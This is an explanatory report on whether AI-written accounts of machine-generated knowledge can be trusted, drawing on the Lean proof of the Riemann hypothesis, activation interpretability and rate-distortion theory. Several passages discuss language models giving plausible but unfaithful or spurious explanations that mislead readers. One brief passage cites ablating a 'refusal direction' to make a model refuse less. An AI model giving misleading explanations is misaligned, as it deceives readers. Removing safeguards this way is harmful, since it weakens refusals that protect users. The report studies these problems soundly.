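# Can AI Translations of Machine-Generated Knowledge Be Trusted?

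## What is being translated, and what would make a translation trustworthy?

AI systems can work things out in forms that people cannot read, such as a formal proof millions of lines long or the numbers a language model computes on its way to an answer. An AI translation of this machine-generated knowledge is an account of it in ordinary language, written by an AI system. Readers seldom have any other access to the original, so they can easily miss errors in the translation.

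According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of computer code, more than any human can digest. Other sciences face a similar difficulty. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo point out in *Explainable AI* (2026) that neural networks now find relationships in data that classical theory cannot reach, in areas from protein folding to turbulence control.

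In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter uses the title phrase for the risk that AI-generated science becomes incompatible with human understanding. He compares it with chess, where players trust programs whose moves they cannot fully explain because the programs are plainly better than they are. A scientific discovery, however, is useful only once it becomes a drug, a material or a policy, and the laboratories and regulators involved in that process need to understand it. Carter therefore wants a "translation layer" between machine science and human science, made up of systems that explain findings rather than make them. His own example of metformin suggests that full understanding is not always necessary, since people have taken the diabetes drug for over 70 years and nobody fully knows how it works. But metformin has a long series of studies and trials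 behind it, run by human researchers, which AI-generated science may lack.

In this report, the *source structure* is the thing that needs explaining, the *translation* is the account of it, and the *translator* is the AI system that writes the account. Some source structures are written out. A formal proof, for example, includes every step but is far too long to read. Others are unwritten. What a language model has learned about the world, or about the question it was given, is stored in numerical states, not sentences. Carter's worry is about what AI systems produce, and he distinguishes it from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside them. In both cases, though, a person reads one machine's description of something in another.

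### Written-out knowledge: a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language that people and AI systems use to write mathematics a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. A Lean proof has to justify every step, including those a journal proof would leave for an expert to fill in, from earlier definitions and theorems, "all the way down to basic axioms and rules", in the words of Lean's official tutorial.

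The tutorial gives a small example, a proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The proof assumes that p and q hold, extracts p and then q from that assumption, and joins them in the opposite order. A human reader would accept this without seeing each step, but Lean requires every one, and a research-level theorem depends on an enormous number of steps about this small. Authors do not type them all, because helper programs (*tactics*) generate much of the routine detail.

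A small program called the *kernel* checks proofs. It does nothing else, according to Lean's reference manual, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a bad proof. Programmers have also written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

The kernel very reliably confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement at the top, but that is all it confirms. It doesn't check what the statement means, a distinction that Lean's guide to validating proofs stresses. For example, if someone put the name of a famous conjecture above the statement 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel would still accept the proof.

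### Unwritten knowledge: activations

A language model splits its input into short pieces of text and represents each piece as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes new lists from the ones below it, and the last layer's lists determine which words the model outputs. The list for one piece of text at one layer is called an *activation*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

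Activations can carry information that appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", the researchers found an active internal component that they associated with Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

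Two numbers specify a point on a map, and three specify a point in a room. An activation in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, so it specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. "High-dimensional" means only that the list is long. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances and angles in it are calculated the same way as on a map.

That arithmetic allows a concept to correspond to a direction. The activation is a list of numbers *h*, and the direction is a list *v* of the same length, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The sum of the products of their matching entries, *v·h*, is a score that measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times *v* from *h* brings the score to zero, and adding more of *v* raises it.

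Some concepts do seem to behave like this, according to evidence reviewed in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026). In early systems that represented each word as its own list of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen". More recently, Arditi and colleagues found a direction associated with refusing requests. The model refused much less when they removed it and more when they added it.

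Not every concept is represented as a direction. Engels and colleagues found that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, which it uses for arithmetic that wraps around from the end of the week to the start. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions, so "blue" would cover all the points in a space of colours that are near enough to typical blues. People can draw the borders of these regions differently. For example, Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one word for both.

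Models can also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. For example, two dimensions can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. An activation of strength 1 along one direction scores −0.5 along each of the other two, so the concepts interfere, but the highest score still identifies the active concept as long as only one is active at a time. As a result, a single number in an activation rarely stands for anything by itself, and a translator cannot decode the activation number by number.

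Researchers have no accepted theory of how meaning is laid out in these spaces. Pierucci and colleagues add that finding a state is different from saying what it means. A team might reliably locate a state, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens, and still have no human concept that fits it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the number of such states in trained models is an open empirical question. If such states are common, some translations will be poor however good the translator is.

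### Opacity

Philosophers of science have discussed a version of this problem in computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He argues that most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow. This goes beyond the division of labour in big science, where the group understands the whole even though no single person does.

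On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, and it can disappear. Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. They pointed out that new mathematics might one day let people solve by hand the equations that now need a computer. Humphreys agreed that this would remove the opacity, but he thought the opacity still mattered for as long as scientists had to work with it.

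The two kinds of source structure are opaque in different ways. A mathematician can, with effort, follow any line of a long Lean proof, but she cannot follow all of it. Anyone with access to the model can quickly print an activation as a whole list of numbers, but can't tell what any part of it means just by reading it. A translation removes neither kind of opacity, because the translator chooses only some of the relevant elements to show the reader.

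### Verified and understood, faithful and plausible

A result is *verified* when a person or a program has checked that it is correct, and *understood* when some person can explain why it holds. For most of the history of mathematics the two came together, because only a person who followed the reasoning could check a proof. Lean can now verify a proof that no person understands. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote in November 2026 that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*).

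People can also understand a proof long before a machine checks it. Specialists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a complete Lean version of it in about eleven days, as Anthropic documents in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

It is easier to say when a proof is verified than when somebody understands it. An essay in Boston Review describes philosophers who equate understanding a proof with reconstructing the plan behind it, and others who equate it with having the abilities that the reasoning requires. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the mathematician Terence Tao uses the word "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof, such as which approaches fail and which steps matter most. Human authors learn this as they work, and some of it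 gets into their writing. A Lean file can pass every check without containing this knowledge, so a translator who wants readers to understand the proof has to add it from another source, and Lean's kernel will not have checked it.

The corresponding distinction for translations is between *faithful*, meaning that each claim is true of the source structure, and *plausible*, meaning that the translation convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), illustrate the difference with a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations from a training set. The generator will get good at producing that sort of explanation, but nothing in its training ties the output to how the model actually decided. They then imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an account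 of the program's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

A fluent claim that nothing in the source structure supports is called a *confabulation*. How hard it is to catch depends on the source. If a translator claims that a Lean proof uses a certain lemma, someone can search the file for it, but an activation has no text to search. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), which studies a method for turning activations into English, calls its better guesses "plausible" rather than "true" because it has no ground truth about the underlying computation. Researchers fall back on indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results on different models and tasks. For that reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*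 (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### Three demands

Even a perfectly faithful translation can mislead. To act on a translation, a reader needs it to make true claims, include everything that matters for her purpose, and indicate which claims are uncertain. These requirements conflict. A single correct remark about a long proof is nearly useless because it leaves out so much, but copying the whole proof to avoid omissions would leave the reader with the text she needed translated.

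How much a translation may leave out depends on what it is for. Vinuesa and colleagues are willing to lose some descriptive accuracy in science if a simpler model exposes a general mechanism. That is reasonable for a physicist looking for a law, but it can be a bad choice for someone who has to decide about a single case.

Suppose a machine has worked out how factor A affects the risk of a disease, and the effect depends on two other factors, B and C. All four combinations of B and C are equally common.

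| B | C | Effect of A on the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| absent | absent | +1 |
| present | absent | +1 |
| absent | present | +1 |
| present | present | −1 |

The average effect is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. A translator writes "A raises the risk," which is true on average but false for a quarter of the people. The English wording doesn't make clear whether the claim is about the average or about each person.

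Now suppose that everyone has factor A and that a treatment removes it. A doctor who relies on the sentence will treat a patient who has both B and C, raising that patient's risk by 1. The omission also matters to a health official concerned only with the population average, even though the sentence is correct about that average. Treating everyone lowers the average risk by 0.5, but treating everyone except people with both B and C would lower it by 0.75.

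One added clause fixes this. "A raises the risk, except in people with both B and C, where it lowers it" is faithful and gives the direction of the effect in every case. However, the translator can write that sentence only if it has examined all four combinations of B and C. If it has examined every group except patients with both, "A raises the risk" fits everything it examined, and the doctor needs a note that nobody has checked patients with both B and C. A general caution that A *may* raise the risk can't replace that note, because it applies equally to all four groups and gives the doctor no reason to be more careful with the unchecked one.

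## Can a theory be too large for a human mind?

The sentence about factor A needed only one more clause because A's effect depended on two other factors. If the effect depended on ten, the table would have 1,024 rows. A doctor could still look up her patient's row, but she might never see how the rows relate to one another.

A theory can be beyond a person's understanding because it is too long to read, because too many of its parts make sense only when considered together, or because it uses concepts the person lacks. More time helps with length, but it helps less with interdependent parts, since a reader who takes them one at a time can miss how they combine. Missing concepts can make even a single sentence impossible to understand.

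### How much a person can hold in mind

*Working memory* is the information a person can keep in mind while using it. In a 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four items, usually between three and five. The better-known figure of seven came from tests in which people could rehearse or group the items, so Cowan concentrated on experiments that made both difficult. In some, an experimenter reads out digits, stops without warning and asks for the most recent ones. In others, coloured squares flash on a screen, and after a short gap the viewer says whether one has changed. People do well with up to about four squares and then get worse.

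Graeme Halford and colleagues tested relations instead of separate items in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They showed 30 academics graphs of invented findings, similar to the table for A, B and C, and asked them to complete a verbal description of each. The effect of one variable depended on the others, so nobody could solve a problem by taking the variables one by one. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, the participants did no better than guessing. The sample was small. The variables were also new to the participants, so an expert who has worked with the same variables for years may do better.

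Human minds are also limited in speed. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Other tasks, from memorising cards to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, give rates of the same order of magnitude. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate ignores the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body. Their objection is fair for the brain as a whole, but it makes little difference to somebody reading a proof.

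### Seventeen million lines

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, with 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He had begun the work in earnest with Claude on October 6. At ten seconds a line, reading the proof once would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. That pace is not slow, since a reader who takes in 10 bits per second absorbs about as much information in ten seconds as 100 characters of ordinary English carry.

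Alpöge published no conventional paper. His announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and news reports widely repeated the figure. He later said that the page count was a joke, as Business Standard reported, and that he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to this problem. He said of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof within days, but even its discoverer could not fully explain it. Alpöge had set the direction, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. According to HeadTopics, he acknowledged that the proof used methods from outside his specialism that he did not sufficiently understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

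The number of lines only partly explains this. Specialists already understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet Claude's Lean version has some fourteen million lines, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A Lean file is long partly because it has to build every tool it uses. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument in the Riemann proof needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the mathematics behind it, much of which had never been in Lean's library. Reading that 6.6% would still take about a year and a half, and the reader would have little help, because only one of the files contained any comments.

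### Does every long proof have a short one?

On November 25, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks. A second edition, written to be more readable, has about 300,000 lines and would take five months.

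Very little of the saving could have come from deleting unused code. Other programmers who tried that with automatic tools could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau told ITHome's source that he had replaced the definitions with what they stood for, which produced one long, flat proof. He looked for ways to simplify that proof, then packed the result back into definitions. This let him simplify across file boundaries. Some parts also needed entirely new arguments.

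This particular proof was far longer than it had to be, but no general rule guarantees that a long proof can be shortened. Suppose a program could calculate, for any mathematical statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. A second program could then find out whether a given statement is provable by checking every string of symbols up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. The first program therefore cannot exist, and some short statements must have extremely long proofs, even at their shortest.

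The argument applies to a fixed set of axioms and doesn't identify which theorems have extremely long proofs. Kurt Gödel pointed out, also in 1936, that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. But mathematicians do know of proofs that have remained long despite attempts to shorten them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. A simpler proof from the 1990s still needed 633 configurations.

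A short proof isn't necessarily readable either. Sernau's team stressed that no mathematician had read all of theirs, and Claude had written all of its code and documentation.

### Attempts at a readable account

The zeros of the zeta function determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average density. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the relevant zeros lie on one line, where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make certain running totals over the primes up to x swing by about x^0.6 instead of x^0.5. When x is ten billion, that is a swing of about a million instead of a hundred thousand.

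An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into fourteen components and summarises it in three steps. The first uses arithmetic to show that a running total of this kind stays below roughly x^0.5 throughout certain long stretches of numbers, which occur arbitrarily far out. The second uses analysis to show that no zero lies to the right of the line, because such a zero would eventually break this bound. The third uses the zeta function's mirror symmetry to rule out zeros on the left.

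A patient reader can follow that summary in a few minutes, but nearly all the difficulty is in the bound on the total. According to the atlas, the bound comes from chains of about √x "theta lifts", which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and from several other advanced theories. A reader who remembers only that "arithmetic supplies the bound" can name the hard part but doesn't understand it.

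The readable papers leave the same step unproved. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, written with Claude and two other AI systems. As he explains on his page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on December 2 with a shorter derivation, but its abstract states that the key arithmetic bound is "*not*" derived there.

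Longer accounts attempt the whole argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* lists one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155. Even at an hour a page, a specialist could finish the longer one in about ten months. But AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent person had fully reviewed either account. The reader's main problem is then whether the account is faithful to the argument, rather than how long it is.

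Mathematicians are already starting to understand some of the ideas. Root.cz describes one of them as a conflict between how divisible certain mathematical objects are and how large they can be. In the simplest version, a whole number divisible by 2^100 is either zero or at least 2^100, so proving that it is smaller than 2^100 also proves that it is zero. A footnote in Alpöge's announcement sketched a related argument for a theorem of Pierre Deligne about finite number systems. Someone posted an AI-generated expansion of the footnote, and in this case, at least, a mathematician read the machine's account closely enough to improve it. Zhang (2026) rewrote it in *On an elementary proof of Weil II* because the AI's version was "not well-polished".

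### Is anything out of reach in principle?

The physicist David Deutsch would expect people to understand the Riemann proof eventually. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being can understand. His argument starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow a program's steps too. He concludes that another mind could be faster or have a larger memory, but that people can make up for both with tools.

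In the late 1970s, K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, who could at first repeat about seven digits. After some 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six. He had learned to pack more into each item, which psychologists call *chunking*, but his working memory had not grown.

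Notation can do the same for relations. Suppose that A raises the risk of a disease when an even number of ten other factors are present, and lowers it when the number is odd. Someone who knows nine of the factors still can't tell whether A raises or lowers the risk. Halford's participants could not have interpreted a graph of this relation, but anyone can count the factors and apply the rule. The rule exists only because the table of all the combinations has a simple pattern. Without a pattern, the full list of rows may be the only accurate description.

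Herbert Simon, who studied both psychology and computing, made a similar point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). People can cope with a complicated system when it divides into parts and most of the interaction happens within those parts. He suggested that important systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding. Whether AI systems will find many theories of that kind is an open question. The Riemann proof doesn't look like one, since people could divide it into components within days.

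Deutsch's argument is also weaker for understanding than for computing. A clerk with enough paper and several lifetimes could carry out every step of Lean's kernel by hand. He would then know that the proof was correct, but not why the theorem was true. Deutsch distinguishes the two and regards explanation as a creative act. But the mathematics of universal computers shows only that the clerk can do the steps. The claim that people can also explain whatever any other mind can explain is plausible but has no comparable proof. Even if Deutsch is right, someone who has to act on a theory next month gets little help from knowing that she could understand it given 24 years.

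### Understanding shared among many people

People can divide the work of understanding a large theory. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than ten thousand pages. Few if any of them had mastered every page. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of over 1,200 pages. The mathematicians' shared understanding was enough to find and repair the gap, although it took about twenty years.

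Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept that a community can understand something that no single member does, but only under certain conditions. Its human members must between them be able to explain, check and contest the result, and they must pass those abilities on to new members. The term "group understanding" would be meaningless if nobody needed to grasp anything.

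By this standard, Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are useful even though he has not proved them. Each is a short statement that one specialist can work on without mastering the other twelve. If people explain all of them, and somebody can explain how they fit together, the community will understand the proof. How well this works depends on how easily the argument can be divided into parts. Sernau shortened the proof by ignoring the existing divisions, and the shortest possible version may be harder to divide among people than a longer one.

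### Does anyone need to understand?

People can reasonably ask why they should take the trouble to understand the new proof. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop the condition from those whose assumptions the proof covers, even if they don't understand the proof.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that the Lean file is a proof in the full sense. They hold that people must be able to share a proof, understand it, and gain insight from it. They note that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so flawless logic cannot be all that mathematicians value. Their account describes well what the Lean file lacks, but it is less convincing as a definition of proof, because the theorem is equally true, and equally usable in proving other theorems, whatever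 one calls the file.

Terence Tao, in a lecture quoted by McBurnett, asked mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining it and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) gives a practical reason to value understanding. MRI scans became much faster after mathematicians and a colleague in engineering worked out how to rebuild an image from far fewer measurements. They could do this because they understood several areas of mathematics well enough to apply them to a new problem. The example shows that understanding is useful, but not that it must always be human.

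Heidari and Mohseni offer reasons for people to understand science that are meant to hold even if AI systems were better than people at every scientific task. Understanding is valuable in itself, they argue, and a society that cannot explain what it relies on cannot notice its mistakes or decide for itself what to do. They also want a check on AI that does not depend entirely on AI. That last reason is stronger for science than for formal mathematics, because nothing can check a theory of disease the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. The kernel is a small program that people can inspect, and it can check a proof that nobody understands.

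Patients could die if doctors had to wait until a treatment was understood before using it, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that nobody has to wait. Doctors already prescribe lithium and metformin without fully knowing how they work. A treatment found by AI could go into use once trials had shown that it worked, labelled as verified but not yet understood. Researchers would then concentrate on explaining the results whose failure would do the most damage. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this takes resources away from finding new treatments. Their proposal also depends on accurate labels, and a fluent AI explanation could make a result look understood when it isn't.

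Physicists have their own version of the dispute. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest that AI systems may develop mathematics they can share with one another but not explain to people, so that insisting on human understanding would only slow them down. They still want AI to produce explicit theories, because a system that only predicts can be retrained when it fails but offers no principle that an experiment could refute. This is a strong argument against pure prediction, but it does not quite establish that people must understand the result, since a theory can be explicit enough for another machine to test and still be unreadable to people.

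In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that scientists with a theory too large for a human mind could use its predictions but could not extend it or tell when it was about to fail. They might also need AI to explain it to them. Much of this has already happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped find the proof, wrote the shorter version and its documentation, and worked on Rubinstein's guide.

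### When a listener stops asking

Even somebody who wants to understand may sensibly give up. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats explanation as a search. The explainer knows a network of concepts, and the listener knows some of them. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept they share and build a path from it to the new one. Each attempt takes time for both of them. The paper assumes that both are honest, want the same thing, and communicate perfectly.

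If the explainer knows *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). If the explainer knows 1,000 concepts, that is 10 attempts when they share 99 and 100 attempts when they share 9. But the listener does not know *K*, and every failure gives her a reason to lower her estimate of it.

Suppose there are 100 concepts to try, and she thinks it equally likely that she shares 20 of them or none. The first attempt then has a 10% chance of success. Suppose an explanation is worth the effort of 20 attempts, so she should continue only while the chance of success is above 5%. The chance falls to 5.1% after five failures and 4.3% after six, so she stops after the sixth. But if she does share 20 concepts, the first six attempts will all fail about a quarter of the time. In those cases she gives up on an available explanation even though she has made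 no mistake.

Truong and colleagues expect people in this position to fall back on trust. They consider it a poor substitute, because someone who takes a result on trust cannot adapt it or explain it to others. Trust is also risky with language models, which can give a convincing but spurious explanation that makes the listener less inclined to ask for a real one next time.

The model overstates the difficulty of explanation in that its explainer tries concepts without knowing which ones the listener is likely to have. An AI translator that knows its reader could start with better guesses, though these will not help if the two share no relevant concept. The model also understates the difficulty, because the listener accepts any path from a shared concept, however long it is.

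## What must be lost when a complex structure is put into words?

Even if the explainer is honest and the listener never gives up, a translation much shorter than its source usually has to leave something out or get something wrong. A drawing problem shows why. Three points on a flat page can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot. The only place on the page equally far from all three corners is the centre of the triangle, which is closer to the corners than they are to one another. The fourth point has to go above the page, forming a pyramid with four triangular faces.

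Any flat picture of those four points therefore gets at least one distance wrong. The best one is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In general, a space with *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* + 1 points that are all equally far apart. A thousand such points need 999 dimensions. In any arrangement of them on a page, the farthest two will be more than 30 times as far apart as the nearest two.

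### Flat maps of cells

Biologists face this problem when they measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Each cell is then a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To look at the data, researchers usually use a program such as UMAP or t-SNE to draw a flat map meant to keep similar cells close together.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much these maps distort the data. On average, fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data were also among its 30 nearest on the map. In data from mouse embryos, they found about 2.5 million small groups of cells where the cells within each group were all equally far apart. Some groups were tightly packed and others widely spread, but they looked the same on the map.

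Reducing data to a map can reverse a conclusion. Chari and Pachter combined two sets of pancreas data using two competing methods. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on the maps one seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all. They estimate that keeping every distance among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That figure comes from a theorem about any set of points, and data with a simple pattern can need far fewer.

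Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that the maps get distances wrong but argue that they are still useful. In their tests, fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours on the map were also its neighbours in the full data, but more than 90% were cells of the same type. On an arbitrary elephant-shaped map made by Chari and Pachter, fewer than 62% of neighbours were of the same type. The cell types had come from grouping the data by computer, which might have favoured the maps, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells of known type and got the same result. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and the full data to check them. That seems right, since a map can show that two cell types are distinct even if it misrepresents the distance between them.

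### How many bits a description needs

Text has a similar limit, which Claude Shannon made exact in 1959 with *rate-distortion theory*. The *rate* is the number of bits in a description, and the *distortion* is the average error when someone rebuilds the original from it. The theory gives the lowest rate for each level of distortion, whatever language or code the writer uses. Anything the writer and the reader both know beforehand, such as the meanings of the words, adds no bits to the description.

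For a quantity that follows a bell curve, with error measured as the squared difference, the lowest rate is

R = ½ log₂(σ² / D),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity and D is the average squared error. Suppose that the variance is 100, so that the quantity typically lies about 10 away from its average. A reader who is told nothing can only guess the average, and her average squared error is 100. One bit can bring that down to 25 and two bits to 6.25, because each further bit divides the error by four. Only a code that describes many such quantities together can get close to these values. A single bit about a single quantity, "above average" or "below average", brings the error down only to about 36.

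*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies the theory to sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The number of directions used measures the length of the explanation, and the error in the activation rebuilt from them measures how unfaithful the explanation is.

The same can be done for an explanation in English. An idealised activation might consist of 4,096 independent numbers with bell-shaped distributions of equal variance. To rebuild it with 70% of the variance captured, and so an error of 30%, a reader needs ½ log₂(1/0.3), or about 0.87 bits, for each number and about 3,560 bits in total. If we assume that a translation has 500 words or word-pieces and that each carries 3 bits, it holds 1,500 bits. Even a perfect writer and a perfect reader could capture only about 40% of the variance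 with that. To reach 70%, each word or word-piece would have to carry more than 7 bits.

Actual translators do far better than the idealised case. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English and then rebuild it from the description alone. The released versions write 130 word-pieces on average, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). In the idealised case, a text of that length could capture about 12% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld report that the versions for Claude models, which write four or five short fragments, capture 60% to 80%.

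They have not broken Shannon's limit. The idealised case is unusually hard, because a bell curve needs more bits than any other distribution with the same variance, and because it assumes equal variance in all directions, whereas real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that 100 of the 4,096 directions account for 80% of the variance, in equal shares, and the other 3,996 share the remaining 20%. A translator can ignore the 3,996, which leaves an error of 20%, and describe the 100 well enough to keep the total error to 30%. That takes 1.5 bits for each of the 100 directions, or 150 bits altogether, which fifty word-pieces could carry.

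Much of an activation can also be predicted from the text the model has just read. In an experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model given only the last 12 word-pieces of that text, with no description of the activation, reconstructed 64% of the variance.

### What goes first

The saving in the example comes from leaving out the 3,996 lower-variance directions entirely, rather than describing them roughly. This is the best use of the translator's words if the aim is to capture variance.

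But variance is a poor guide to importance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input, one easy and one hard. Both answers were equally part of its task, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A translation that left out the hard feature would lose half of what the network was computing, but this would lower its score by only about 5 points. An earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), speculates that the most complex and interesting signals in brains may also be in the low-variance part that standard analyses neglect.

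Rare facts can be lost in the same way. If a yes-or-no property is coded as 1 or 0, its variance is 0.25 when half of all patients have it but only about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. A translator of medical records that is scored on squared error can therefore gain about 25 times as much by reporting a patient's sex as by reporting a rare and deadly allergy.

Shannon's theory allows measures of error other than squared error. If missing the patient's allergy counts as a thousand times worse than getting the patient's sex wrong, the best short description will mention the allergy first. But somebody has to set those weights, which requires already knowing what matters. A doctor knows that allergies matter, but when a machine has only just produced a theory, there may be nobody who knows which parts of it matter.

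### Words that do not exist yet

A translator could avoid nearly all of these losses by spelling out the activation's 4,096 numbers in English, starting with "minus zero point three one". Nobody would understand the activation any better, but the example still counts against the argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) that language must lose something because it is discrete and a model's workings are continuous. Cheng compares describing a model to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, but the tiles can be as small as anyone likes, and computers store a model's numbers with limited precision anyway.

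Cheng also argues that readable rules could never capture a model's valuable abilities, because the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s were much weaker than today's models. But the weakness of those systems shows only that the rules people managed to write down were not good enough. He is right that a reader cannot tell from a description alone whether what it leaves out is essential.

The spelled-out numbers lack concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For example, researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the unit tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new word would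 remind readers that nobody has checked this assumption.

They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since people can always explain a new idea with a longer description. They concede that this may be possible, but point out that without the word "house", speakers would have to describe a house every time and could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". On this view, a missing word mainly makes explanations longer, which is still a serious problem for a reader who can keep only a few items in mind at once.

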